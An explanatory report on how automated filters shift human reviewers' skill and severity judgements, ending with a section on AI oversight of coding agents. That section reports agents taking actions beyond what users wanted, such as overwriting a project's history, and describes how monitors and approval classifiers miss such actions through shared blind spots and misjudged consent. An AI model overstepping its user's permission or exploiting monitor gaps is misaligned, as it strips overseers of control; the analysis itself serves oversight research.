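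A bigger difference is that the organisation in the model knows as soon as its checker fails. A moderation filter could appear to work normally while missing a new kind of abuse, and the company would not know to start retraining people. In the model, skilled people also add evidence about the same items as the checker, whereas nobody looks at the items a moderation filter removes. Reviewers' skill with extreme content helps mainly with the few extreme items left in the queue, and a better filter may leave even fewer.

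### How much skill to keep in reserve

Training new people takes time, so an organisation that wants to keep detecting errors throughout a failure needs some spare skill when it begins. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left after three rounds of loss, it must start with

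1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The required reserve grows quickly if skill fades faster or training takes longer. With a loss of 15% per period and a wait of six periods, the reserve would be 1 / 0.85⁵, or about 2.25. These loss rates are hypothetical, and a moderation company would have to measure how fast its own reviewers lose skill before using the formula. It would need a smaller reserve if its reviewers regained skill by doing the work during the failure, or if new people were already in training.

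An organisation could also set a minimum standard, such as always being able to detect at least half of errors without the checker. In Gan and Gan's simulation, this standard doesn't raise the total cost of training, practice and missed errors for organisations with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, the standard raises the total cost by about 15%, but that total is still well below the totals with the weaker checkers.

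### Is lost skill an acceptable price?

If the filter stays better than people, it may not matter much that people get worse. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, endoscopists can focus more on other things, such as parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

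A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much patients can gain from AI support. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, according to Sánchez. The AI also cut scan-reading work by 44%, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial did not test how well the radiologists could read scans without AI afterwards, though that may not matter to a patient who gets an earlier diagnosis.

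The simulation also gives this view some support. Over the long run, including the periods when the checker is down, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The order reverses while the checker is down, when the first misses 41.3% of errors and the second misses 23.0%, but the checker works 80% of the time.

That comparison assumes errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If errors were more than about 2.7 times as common during failures, and both organisations kept the same policies, the one with the best checker would miss more overall. On a platform, abusers could easily cause such a surge, because they have an incentive to post more once they find something the filter misses. An overall total also counts every miss equally, but a company might reasonably accept many more missed insults to avoid missing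 one child in danger.

It is also harder to judge whether the filter is better than people if the people have got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have made AI look more useful in trials than it was. In their study, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in about three percentage points more patients than unaided endoscopists did in the same months, but in about three points fewer than the same endoscopists had before the AI arrived. Meta's claim that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people could be inflated in the same way if its reviewers have lost skill. Meta could check this by giving its AI a gold set that its reviewers judged before the AI took over, and comparing the two sets of answers.

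## How does judgement shift when severe cases become rare?

When a filter makes severe cases rare, reviewers can judge differently even if their skill hasn't changed. They may miss more of the severe cases that remain, or they may start to treat milder cases as severe. Experiments have produced both effects, and the feedback people get seems to influence which one occurs.

### How the criterion changes a reviewer's mistakes

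Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it breaks the rules. The evidence averages −d′/2 for harmless items and d′/2 for violating ones, and it varies around each average in a bell curve. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence exceeds the criterion, c. Two formulas then give the share of violating items the reviewer flags (hits) and the share of harmless items they flag (false alarms):

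hits: H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarms: F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table takes the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2, working through the example's queue of 10,000 items, and adds the results for a higher criterion:

| | Criterion of 0 | Criterion of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 60% |
| False alarms | 16% | 4% |
| Violations missed | 400 | 1,000 |
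| Harmless items taken down | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total mistakes | 1,600 | 1,300 |

With the same d′ but the higher criterion, the reviewer misses 600 more violations but makes fewer mistakes overall, because three-quarters of the queue is harmless. Raising the criterion can therefore be a sensible response to low prevalence. If p is the prevalence, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by setting

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

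For violations in the queue, this gives a criterion of about 0.55. But if the reviewer's task is to pick out the 25 extreme items, and d′ is still 2, the criterion rises to about 3. The reviewer would then catch about 2% of extreme items, and would probably find one or none of the 25. A criterion of 0 would be best only if missing one extreme item were as bad as 399 false alarms. A company may well think missing a child in danger is that bad, but its reviewers might not act accordingly if it scores them on overall accuracy.

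### Missing what is rare

People become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search displays for a target and varied how often it appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group later found it in simulated airport screening, where people missed far more guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did.

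*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 results from 29 publications. Each result compared people's performance when about half the displays contained a target with their performance when between 1% and 30% did. The criterion was higher at low prevalence by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80, negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence score from the other). This measures the shift against the usual variation in people's scores, so it doesn't mean that c itself rose by 1.80. Sensitivity showed no reliable change.

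The estimated average shift may be too large. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. They also couldn't get the data they needed for more than half of the roughly 140 results that qualified. They still expect nearly all future studies of this kind to find a shift in the same direction, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

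In the meta-analysis, radiologists and airport screeners appeared to shift their criterion about as much as untrained volunteers did. Radiologists who read screening mammograms work at very low prevalence, since only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Extreme items in the example's queue are slightly rarer, at 2.5 per 1,000 (0.25%). Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. The shift was larger when prevalence fell further, so the published average might understate the shift at 0.25%.

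Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found them all. In the paper's own study of 141 students, those who found more rare targets also tended to search for longer before giving up. Moderators who have a few seconds for each post and a daily quota may not have time to do this.

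Giving up early is a different mistake from raising the criterion. A moderator may stop watching a ten-minute video before the violent part because the last hundred long videos were harmless, and so miss violence they would have recognised immediately. A short comment leaves much less to search, so this part of the low-prevalence effect probably applies more to long videos and crowded images than to text.

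### Widening the category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for others that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

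The same thing happened with more complex judgements. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge more of the ambiguous faces as threatening. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. For some of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching.

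This effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, still appeared when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the most consistent students seems to have reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Content moderation often involves judgements like these. No test can confirm that a comment is a threat the way a biopsy can confirm a radiologist's reading. For the same reason, Levari and colleagues compared how people judged similar items early and late in the experiment instead of calculating d′ or c. But moderators have written rules that define a threat, whereas the students had to rely on their own idea of one. Detailed rules might limit the drift, though these experiments didn't test that.

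If reviewers begin to count milder cases as severe when severe cases become rare, their company may not notice that its filter is working. Suppose the number of real threats in its audits halves while reviewers start counting angry insults as threats. The measured rate of threats could stay the same, and managers might conclude that the filter had achieved nothing.

### How feedback may decide between the two

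In many experiments on the low-prevalence effect, people learned after every answer whether they were right, but Levari and colleagues gave no such feedback. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explained the opposite results. In the first experiment, 51 people judged whether dots were blue, with and without feedback, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% partway through each round. After the change, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. A second experiment, using shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results unless people had already done a round with feedback.

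Lyu and colleagues propose that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Someone who gets feedback notices their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of the dots they could get wrong are purple, so they see many false alarms and become more cautious about saying "blue". Someone without feedback knows only their own answers. They notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying "blue" more often.

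Feedback can also affect people's judgement after it stops. People who began with feedback stayed cautious in the next round, when they no longer got any. In Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who had judged lesions with feedback when disease was rare were also more cautious in the following round.

Removing feedback often shrinks or eliminates the low-prevalence effect without reversing it, so feedback doesn't explain everything. In the skin lesion study, people without feedback shifted slightly in the opposite direction, but the shift could be due to chance. According to Lyu and colleagues, fingerprint examiners became more cautious with feedback and showed no shift in either direction without it. Caruso and colleagues, summarizing *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, report the same pattern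 in both experts and novices who had to tell cancerous blood cells from healthy ones.

In the meta-analysis, feedback after every answer made the shift about 0.97 standard deviations larger, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback could therefore make very little difference or roughly double the shift. The low-prevalence effect is well established, but how much it depends on feedback is much less certain.

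It may also matter which mistakes people hear about. Kunar and colleagues asked students to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed one. After each block of images, the researchers gave some students invented feedback that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. These students then missed fewer cancers than students who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not change. Each group had only 20 students. The result suggests that occasional feedback about misses can lower the criterion, even though feedback on every answer tends to raise it.

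### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the work on concept change. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with coloured stimuli. But a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that nominates the original work for replication, describes a student's failed online attempt. The commenter had reproduced the original analysis of the first dot experiment, so the failure isn't evidence of an error in the calculations. Online participants see colours on different screens and may pay less attention, which could hide a real effect.

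The effect also varies with the subject and the person. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites studies in which people widened their idea of an overweight body as such bodies became rare, but only when they judged women. This suggests that the shift depends partly on what people already believe about what they are judging. Some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect at all, according to *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Ammalainen and Eppinger. Most participants in the original experiments were students of about 20, so the results may overstate how much an older workforce would shift.

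There are also several possible explanations for this shift. People may be correcting for how often they say "no", as Lyu and colleagues suggest. Or each judgement may depend partly on the last few items and answers, even when prevalence stays the same. If most recent dots were very purple, the next ambiguous dot looks blue by comparison. On this view, ordinary carry-over from one item to the next produces concept change when the mix of items changes, without any special mechanism.

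Albrecht and Spektor tested whether learning from a sequence of examples was enough to produce the effect by training a small neural network on items from two categories and making one category rare halfway through. The network did the opposite of Levari's students, recognising almost every item from the common category but only 61% of those from the rare one. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that people must be doing something more than simple sequential learning. However, the network had learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, so its behaviour also fits the finding that people with feedback become more cautious.

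### Severity compared with what came before

The comparison explanation matters most for severity ratings, because reviewers have to place items on a scale as well as decide whether they break a rule. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when something seems milder after a worse example, or worse after a milder one. Levari and colleagues cite studies from 1976 and 2016 that found contrast effects in judgements of how serious a crime was.

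Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, turns this into a calculation. It assumes that people judge an item by its position between the mildest and worst items they remember, and by the share of those items that it exceeds. In the simplest version, the two count equally:

judged severity = ½ × position in the range + ½ × share of other items that are milder

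Suppose a reviewer remembers nine items with true severities of 1 to 9, and one of them is a threat with a severity of 5. The threat is halfway along the range and worse than half of the other items, so the reviewer judges it to be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose a filter takes away the three worst items, and the reviewer sees three milder ones instead:

| Severities the reviewer remembers | Position of the threat in the range | Share of other items that are milder | Judged severity |
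|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The same threat now seems close to the worst thing the reviewer has seen. In the last row, the reviewer still remembers one extreme item, and the threat's judged severity rises only about half as much. Some experimental evidence supports this part of the theory. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari found in 2022 that concept change shrank or disappeared when the range of the rare category expanded at the same time.

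If the theory is right, a reviewer's sense of severity depends both on how many extreme items they see and on whether they still see or remember at least a few. A moderator who spent years looking at torture videos may keep that reference point for a long time, while a recruit who has only worked with a filter may never have had it. The theory doesn't specify how long such memories last, and most of these experiments took less than a day, so they can't show whether ratings drift over months.

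Contrast would also affect reviewers who see too much extreme content. After a morning of beheading videos, a credible death threat might seem minor. This effect should fade once the mix of items changes, whereas the numbing discussed earlier might not.

### What this means for the review queue

In the example, letting the filter remove items by itself cuts the share of extreme items that reviewers see from one in 34 to one in 400, which is lower than most of the experiments tested. The share of items that break any rule falls from about 54% to 25%, a smaller change than in most of the experiments.

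The rates of violations and extreme items needn't fall together. If a language model cleared 5,000 harmless items from the queue, half of the remaining 5,000 would break the rules, but extreme items would still be one in 200. Reviewers might then flag ordinary violations readily but rarely expect an extreme one.

Concept change has most room to operate on the queue's many borderline items, since people in the experiments changed their minds about ambiguous items much more than clear ones. Suppose reviewers must escalate extreme items to a specialist, and their d′ for telling extreme items from the rest is 2. These are the results for different criteria:

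| Criterion for "extreme" | Extreme items escalated (of 25) | Other items escalated (of 9,975) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (more cautious) | 15 | 400 |
| 0 | 21 | 1,600 |
| −0.5 (wider category) | 23 | 3,100 |

A reviewer who is cautious about escalating misses ten extreme items, which could include a case of a child in danger. A reviewer who counts more posts as extreme misses only two, but sends the specialists almost twice as many false alarms as a reviewer with a criterion of 0. The specialists may then fall behind or start to skim. If the company removes escalated posts automatically, it will also remove many users' posts that were merely rude.

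Real moderators' judgement could shift either way depending on their feedback, and the evidence does not show which. Moderators often get no feedback, and immediate feedback on every item is hardly possible in this work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who checked for fake IDs, makes the same point about their job, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known.

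Judging from experiments on dots, faces and research proposals, moderators seem more likely to widen their idea of severe content than to become much more cautious about posts they can see clearly. It is also plausible that experienced moderators would hardly shift at all, like the fingerprint examiners who got no feedback. For long videos, missing rare content still seems the greater risk, because people can give up searching early whether or not they get feedback.

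The feedback moderators get could change this. If they mostly hear about successful appeals, which reveal wrongful removals, they may become more cautious about removing content. If auditors mostly tell them about missed violations, they may flag more, as Kunar's students did. Someone who checks only moderators' overall accuracy could easily overlook either change.

Training may also affect judgement. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), paid annotators practised on 30 comments chosen as examples of violations and saw the correct answer after each one. They got no feedback in the main task. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which practice with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report a target afterwards. New moderators who train on a set full of violations might therefore start with a low criterion, whatever the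 prevalence in their queue. How long that would last on the job is unknown.

### Tests on harmful content

No published experiment seems to have changed how often moderators saw extreme content and then measured how they judged the rest. The nearest evidence comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), in which people rated online comments and answered questions about their own experiences. About 77% said they had witnessed toxic content online. Their odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.78 times those of people who had not. If someone without that experience would call a comment toxic half the time, someone with it would do so about 44% of the time.

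A contrast effect would produce this result, and the researchers suggest that people who have seen worse may excuse milder abuse. They also mention desensitisation, which would produce the same pattern in these data. People's judgements could also affect whether they say they have witnessed toxic content, but someone who considers few comments toxic is less likely to say so, which would produce the opposite of the difference the study found. People rated the comments before answering questions about their past experience, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered.

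People who had been targets of toxic content showed the opposite pattern, with 1.48 times the odds of calling a new comment toxic. Counting only the harmful posts a reviewer has seen would miss this difference.

Judgements of hate speech also shift for reasons unrelated to the posts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared the labels people gave to the same kinds of tweets in five different screen layouts. The layout changed the share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive and the performance of models trained on those labels. The researchers suspected that the order of the tweets also mattered but had not yet tested it. A company comparing its reviewers' ratings before and after introducing a filter would need to keep the layout the same, or it might mistake the effect of a new layout for an effect of the filter.

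A proper test on moderators looks feasible. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 199 people at a global moderation company for *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, and found that moderators became more likely to believe false claims they had seen while working. Researchers could study severity in a similar way, by giving two groups of moderators the same 100 borderline posts, mixed into queues with different numbers of extreme items. Neither queue would need more extreme items than moderators already see in an ordinary day. If the groups rated the borderline posts differently, the company would know that its filter was changing how reviewers judged the remaining posts.

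## What happens when AI oversight sends only the hard cases to people?

AI companies have to check what their systems produce, because a language model can delete a customer's database or explain how to make a weapon. No company employs enough people to review everything its models write or do, so software does most of the checking and passes a small share of cases to a person. If it passes on only the cases that are hard for it to judge, people may never see the worst outputs.

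### What people still read

Until 2022, people did most of the labelling that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Contractors read two answers from a model and chose the less harmful one, and engineers trained the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. The contractors had to read some of the worst things a model could write, so they ran some of the same risks of trauma as content moderators.

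In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model labels harmful answers instead of people. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle written by people, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. It then produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Anthropic used about 183,000 of these comparisons to make the model harmless, alongside about 135,000 human comparisons to make it helpful.

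Companies now combine human and machine feedback. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow written policies, according to its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also uses classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data, such as sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 still had a section on crowd workers, who compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. There seem to be no published figures for how many of the worst outputs these workers read.

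People also read some users' conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when it detects a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation. The team can ban the user, and the company may tell the police if the threat is serious and imminent. This resembles a moderator's review queue, except that one side of each conversation comes from the company's own product.

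More recently, people have also begun to review software agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands or editing files. Many agents stop and ask their user before a risky step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

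Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier decides whether each risky action can go ahead, and the user sees few of the decisions.

AI companies also monitor the agents their own employees use. OpenAI has its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read nearly all the work of its internal coding agents, and people review the more serious alerts. In five months the system monitored tens of millions of runs and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, according to IT Brief UK, a trade publication. Even if people read all those alerts, they saw fewer than one run in 10,000 this way.

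### When should software ask a person?

Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has a probability p of being harmful. Letting a harmful action through costs M, and interrupting a person costs A. If the person always judges correctly, the software should ask whenever

p × M > A

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that should have been blocked and a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary interruption. With those penalties, the software should send an action to a person for review if there is more than a 2% chance that it should be blocked.

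Real reviewers miss some harmful actions. If they catch a share h, asking them prevents only that share of the harm, and the rule becomes

p × h × M > A

A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions is worth interrupting only when the chance of harm is above 4%. The software should send fewer cases to a less reliable reviewer.

Many systems use a simpler rule, which engineers call routing by uncertainty, and send people whatever the monitor can't classify with confidence. For example, a moderation filter may send reviewers only the items that score between its two thresholds. This rule is based on the assumption that people help most with items in the middle of the scale, which is often but not always true.

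A method called learning to defer instead compares the software with the person. Engineers train it on past cases for which they have the right answer and a person's decision, so that it can predict who is more likely to be right about a new case. In its simplest form, it sends a case to a person when

chance that the person is right > chance that the software is right

For example, a model may be 85% confident that a comment in a Flemish dialect is harmless. If a reviewer who speaks the dialect would be right 95% of the time, the comment should go to the reviewer despite the model's high confidence. But if the model is uncertain about an obscure command and the user doesn't understand it either, asking the user achieves little. Turan describes two refinements. FALCON accounts for expert fatigue, and DeCCaF limits how many cases each expert receives.

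Learning to defer can therefore find some cases that a monitor would wrongly have settled alone, but it needs such cases in its training data. If all the human decisions come from the old review queue, the selective labels problem returns, and the data provide little evidence about what people would have noticed in other cases.

### Confident mistakes

All these rules depend on the software's own estimates. If a monitor gives a disastrous command a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the command will run without anyone seeing it, however good the reviewers are.

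Sending only the hard cases to people lets some harmful actions through even when the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the monitor assigns a million actions a 0.1% chance of being harmful and another 10,000 actions a 10% chance. Each group contains about 1,000 harmful actions. If people review only actions with a chance above 2%, they will see the 10,000 but not the million, which are allowed without review. They will therefore miss about half of the harmful actions. Reviewing both groups would take about 100 times as much work.

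An inaccurate monitor can do worse, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how. Auto mode allows harmless steps, such as reading a file, without checking them. Other actions go to a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The user gets involved only after a block, when Claude asks for permission or the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user is never asked to approve an action that the classifier allows.

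Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its employees were using, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the reasoning step cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40. It also let through about nine of the 52 overeager actions, compared with three or four for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

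In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history, which was far more drastic than the request allowed. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

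These mistakes suggest a different rule, which would send people the most severe actions regardless of the monitor's confidence. If every mass deletion went to the user, the classifier's mistakes about consent would matter less. Auto mode already does something similar for sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The company designed the classifier never to approve this, so a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Extending this to every dangerous-looking command would bring back many of the prompts that auto mode is meant to avoid.

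Routing by severity also works only if the software can detect severity. It would not help with a quietly worded threat that a monitor misclassifies as a joke. Someone has to search the cases the monitor rated safe to find such mistakes. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in the 2010s with classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or pornography. They paid online workers to find pages the classifiers would get wrong, with more pay for errors the classifier made with higher confidence. The workers found errors more often than checks of a sample of pages did. A company can use this approach only on material that people can search.

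### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second monitor might catch what the first one misses, but this works much better if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% will still get past, and the company may wrongly believe the second monitor has made it safer.

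Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

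Neither study tested monitors on harmful agent behaviour. Test questions have fixed answers, and a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a destructive command. Still, the results give reason to doubt that one model can reliably find another's mistakes when both learned from much of the same text. The problem could be worse when the monitor and the agent come from the same company, which may have trained both on the same mistaken idea of what is acceptable.

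OpenAI has used one of its most capable models as its main monitor, but it also runs other monitors, including older models, on the same work. An older model may flag fewer problems overall but still flag one that the newer model misses. *CoT Monitoring* describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which GPT-4o effectively monitored a stronger model, so a useful monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches.

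To limit how much the agent's view of a situation affects the classifier, Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. A version that could see all of this did worse on the overeager actions in the company's tests. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. But hiding the explanations can't remove a mistake that both models learned in training.

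Blind spots that people and AI monitors share are hard to measure from ordinary use. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported separately and found others they had not, according to IT Brief UK. This is encouraging for problems that people notice. But if an agent does something harmful that the employee doesn't notice and the monitor doesn't flag, there is no record of it, and the monitor still seems to have caught everything.

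### Would people have caught the mistakes?

People often miss what a monitor misses, according to the largest test of this kind. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

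They blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have blocked about half a percentage point less.

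The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, blocking only six of 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. A company that relies on people to catch a monitor's confident mistakes should therefore test them on those mistakes, because their overall score may overstate how many they would catch.

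The study probably understates how good human review can be. The testers worked in a test environment, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, and a programmer whose own project was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In its earlier account of auto mode, the company said that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

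Ordinary users don't seem to be that careful. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier account. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate isn't a mistake in itself, but users probably don't think hard about each one. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people will push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

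*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that part of the fault lies in how companies design agents. Users have to judge each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences while trying to finish their own work. To do that well, they need to follow a long and varied stream of information, which agents present in a way that suits the software more than the person. When decisions are routine, people tend to judge quickly and intuitively.

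Reading more carefully may not be enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks rather than checks designed to reveal what might be wrong. A monitor that sends an agent's work to a person might help by flagging the suspected problem, but this might also draw attention away from problems the monitor missed.

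### Limited attention

The strongest argument for sending people only some cases is that their attention runs out. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster or otherwise differed from the rest, so fatigue or habit may not explain the whole drop. The rarity of dangerous commands could also have contributed, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

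With Turan's costs, a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions is worth interrupting when the chance of danger is above about 12%. If the reviewer catches 5%, the threshold rises to 40%. An agent that asks about everything can therefore lower a reviewer's catch rate so far that asking is mostly no longer worthwhile.

Turan simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan alone had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A set of rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action above a set threshold to a single reviewer.

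When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything, because the model could not reliably tell the dangerous actions from the rest. The simulation then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. This reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C cases, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × cases beyond C)

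With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at the start, half of them by the 50th case and a fifth from the 65th case onwards. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the software allowed them or because the reviewer missed them:

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Best share to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
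|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending people every case was always worse than sending about two-thirds. Two-thirds is still far more than most real systems send, so the simulation does not support showing people only a handful of cases. The best share would be lower if the monitor were better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, or if most actions were plainly safe, as in ordinary work.

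More capacity helped about as much as better targeting. For a reviewer who tires after 25 cases, sending the best share instead of everything cut the danger let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity while still sending everything cut it to 39%, and doing both cut it to 22%. A company could get a similar benefit by adding a second reviewer, or possibly by giving the first one a break, though the formula doesn't include breaks.

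No real reviewers took part in this simulation. Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that a study of people would have to measure how quickly they do. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is especially generous given that Anthropic's testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early on. If people are that unreliable from the start, fatigue removes less protection, but there is also less reason to ask them to review.

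Turan also asked a language model to label the actions while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about rules. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among all three was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). People might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers. But if they differ this much, the choice of reviewer for a hard case could matter as much as whether a person reviews it at all.

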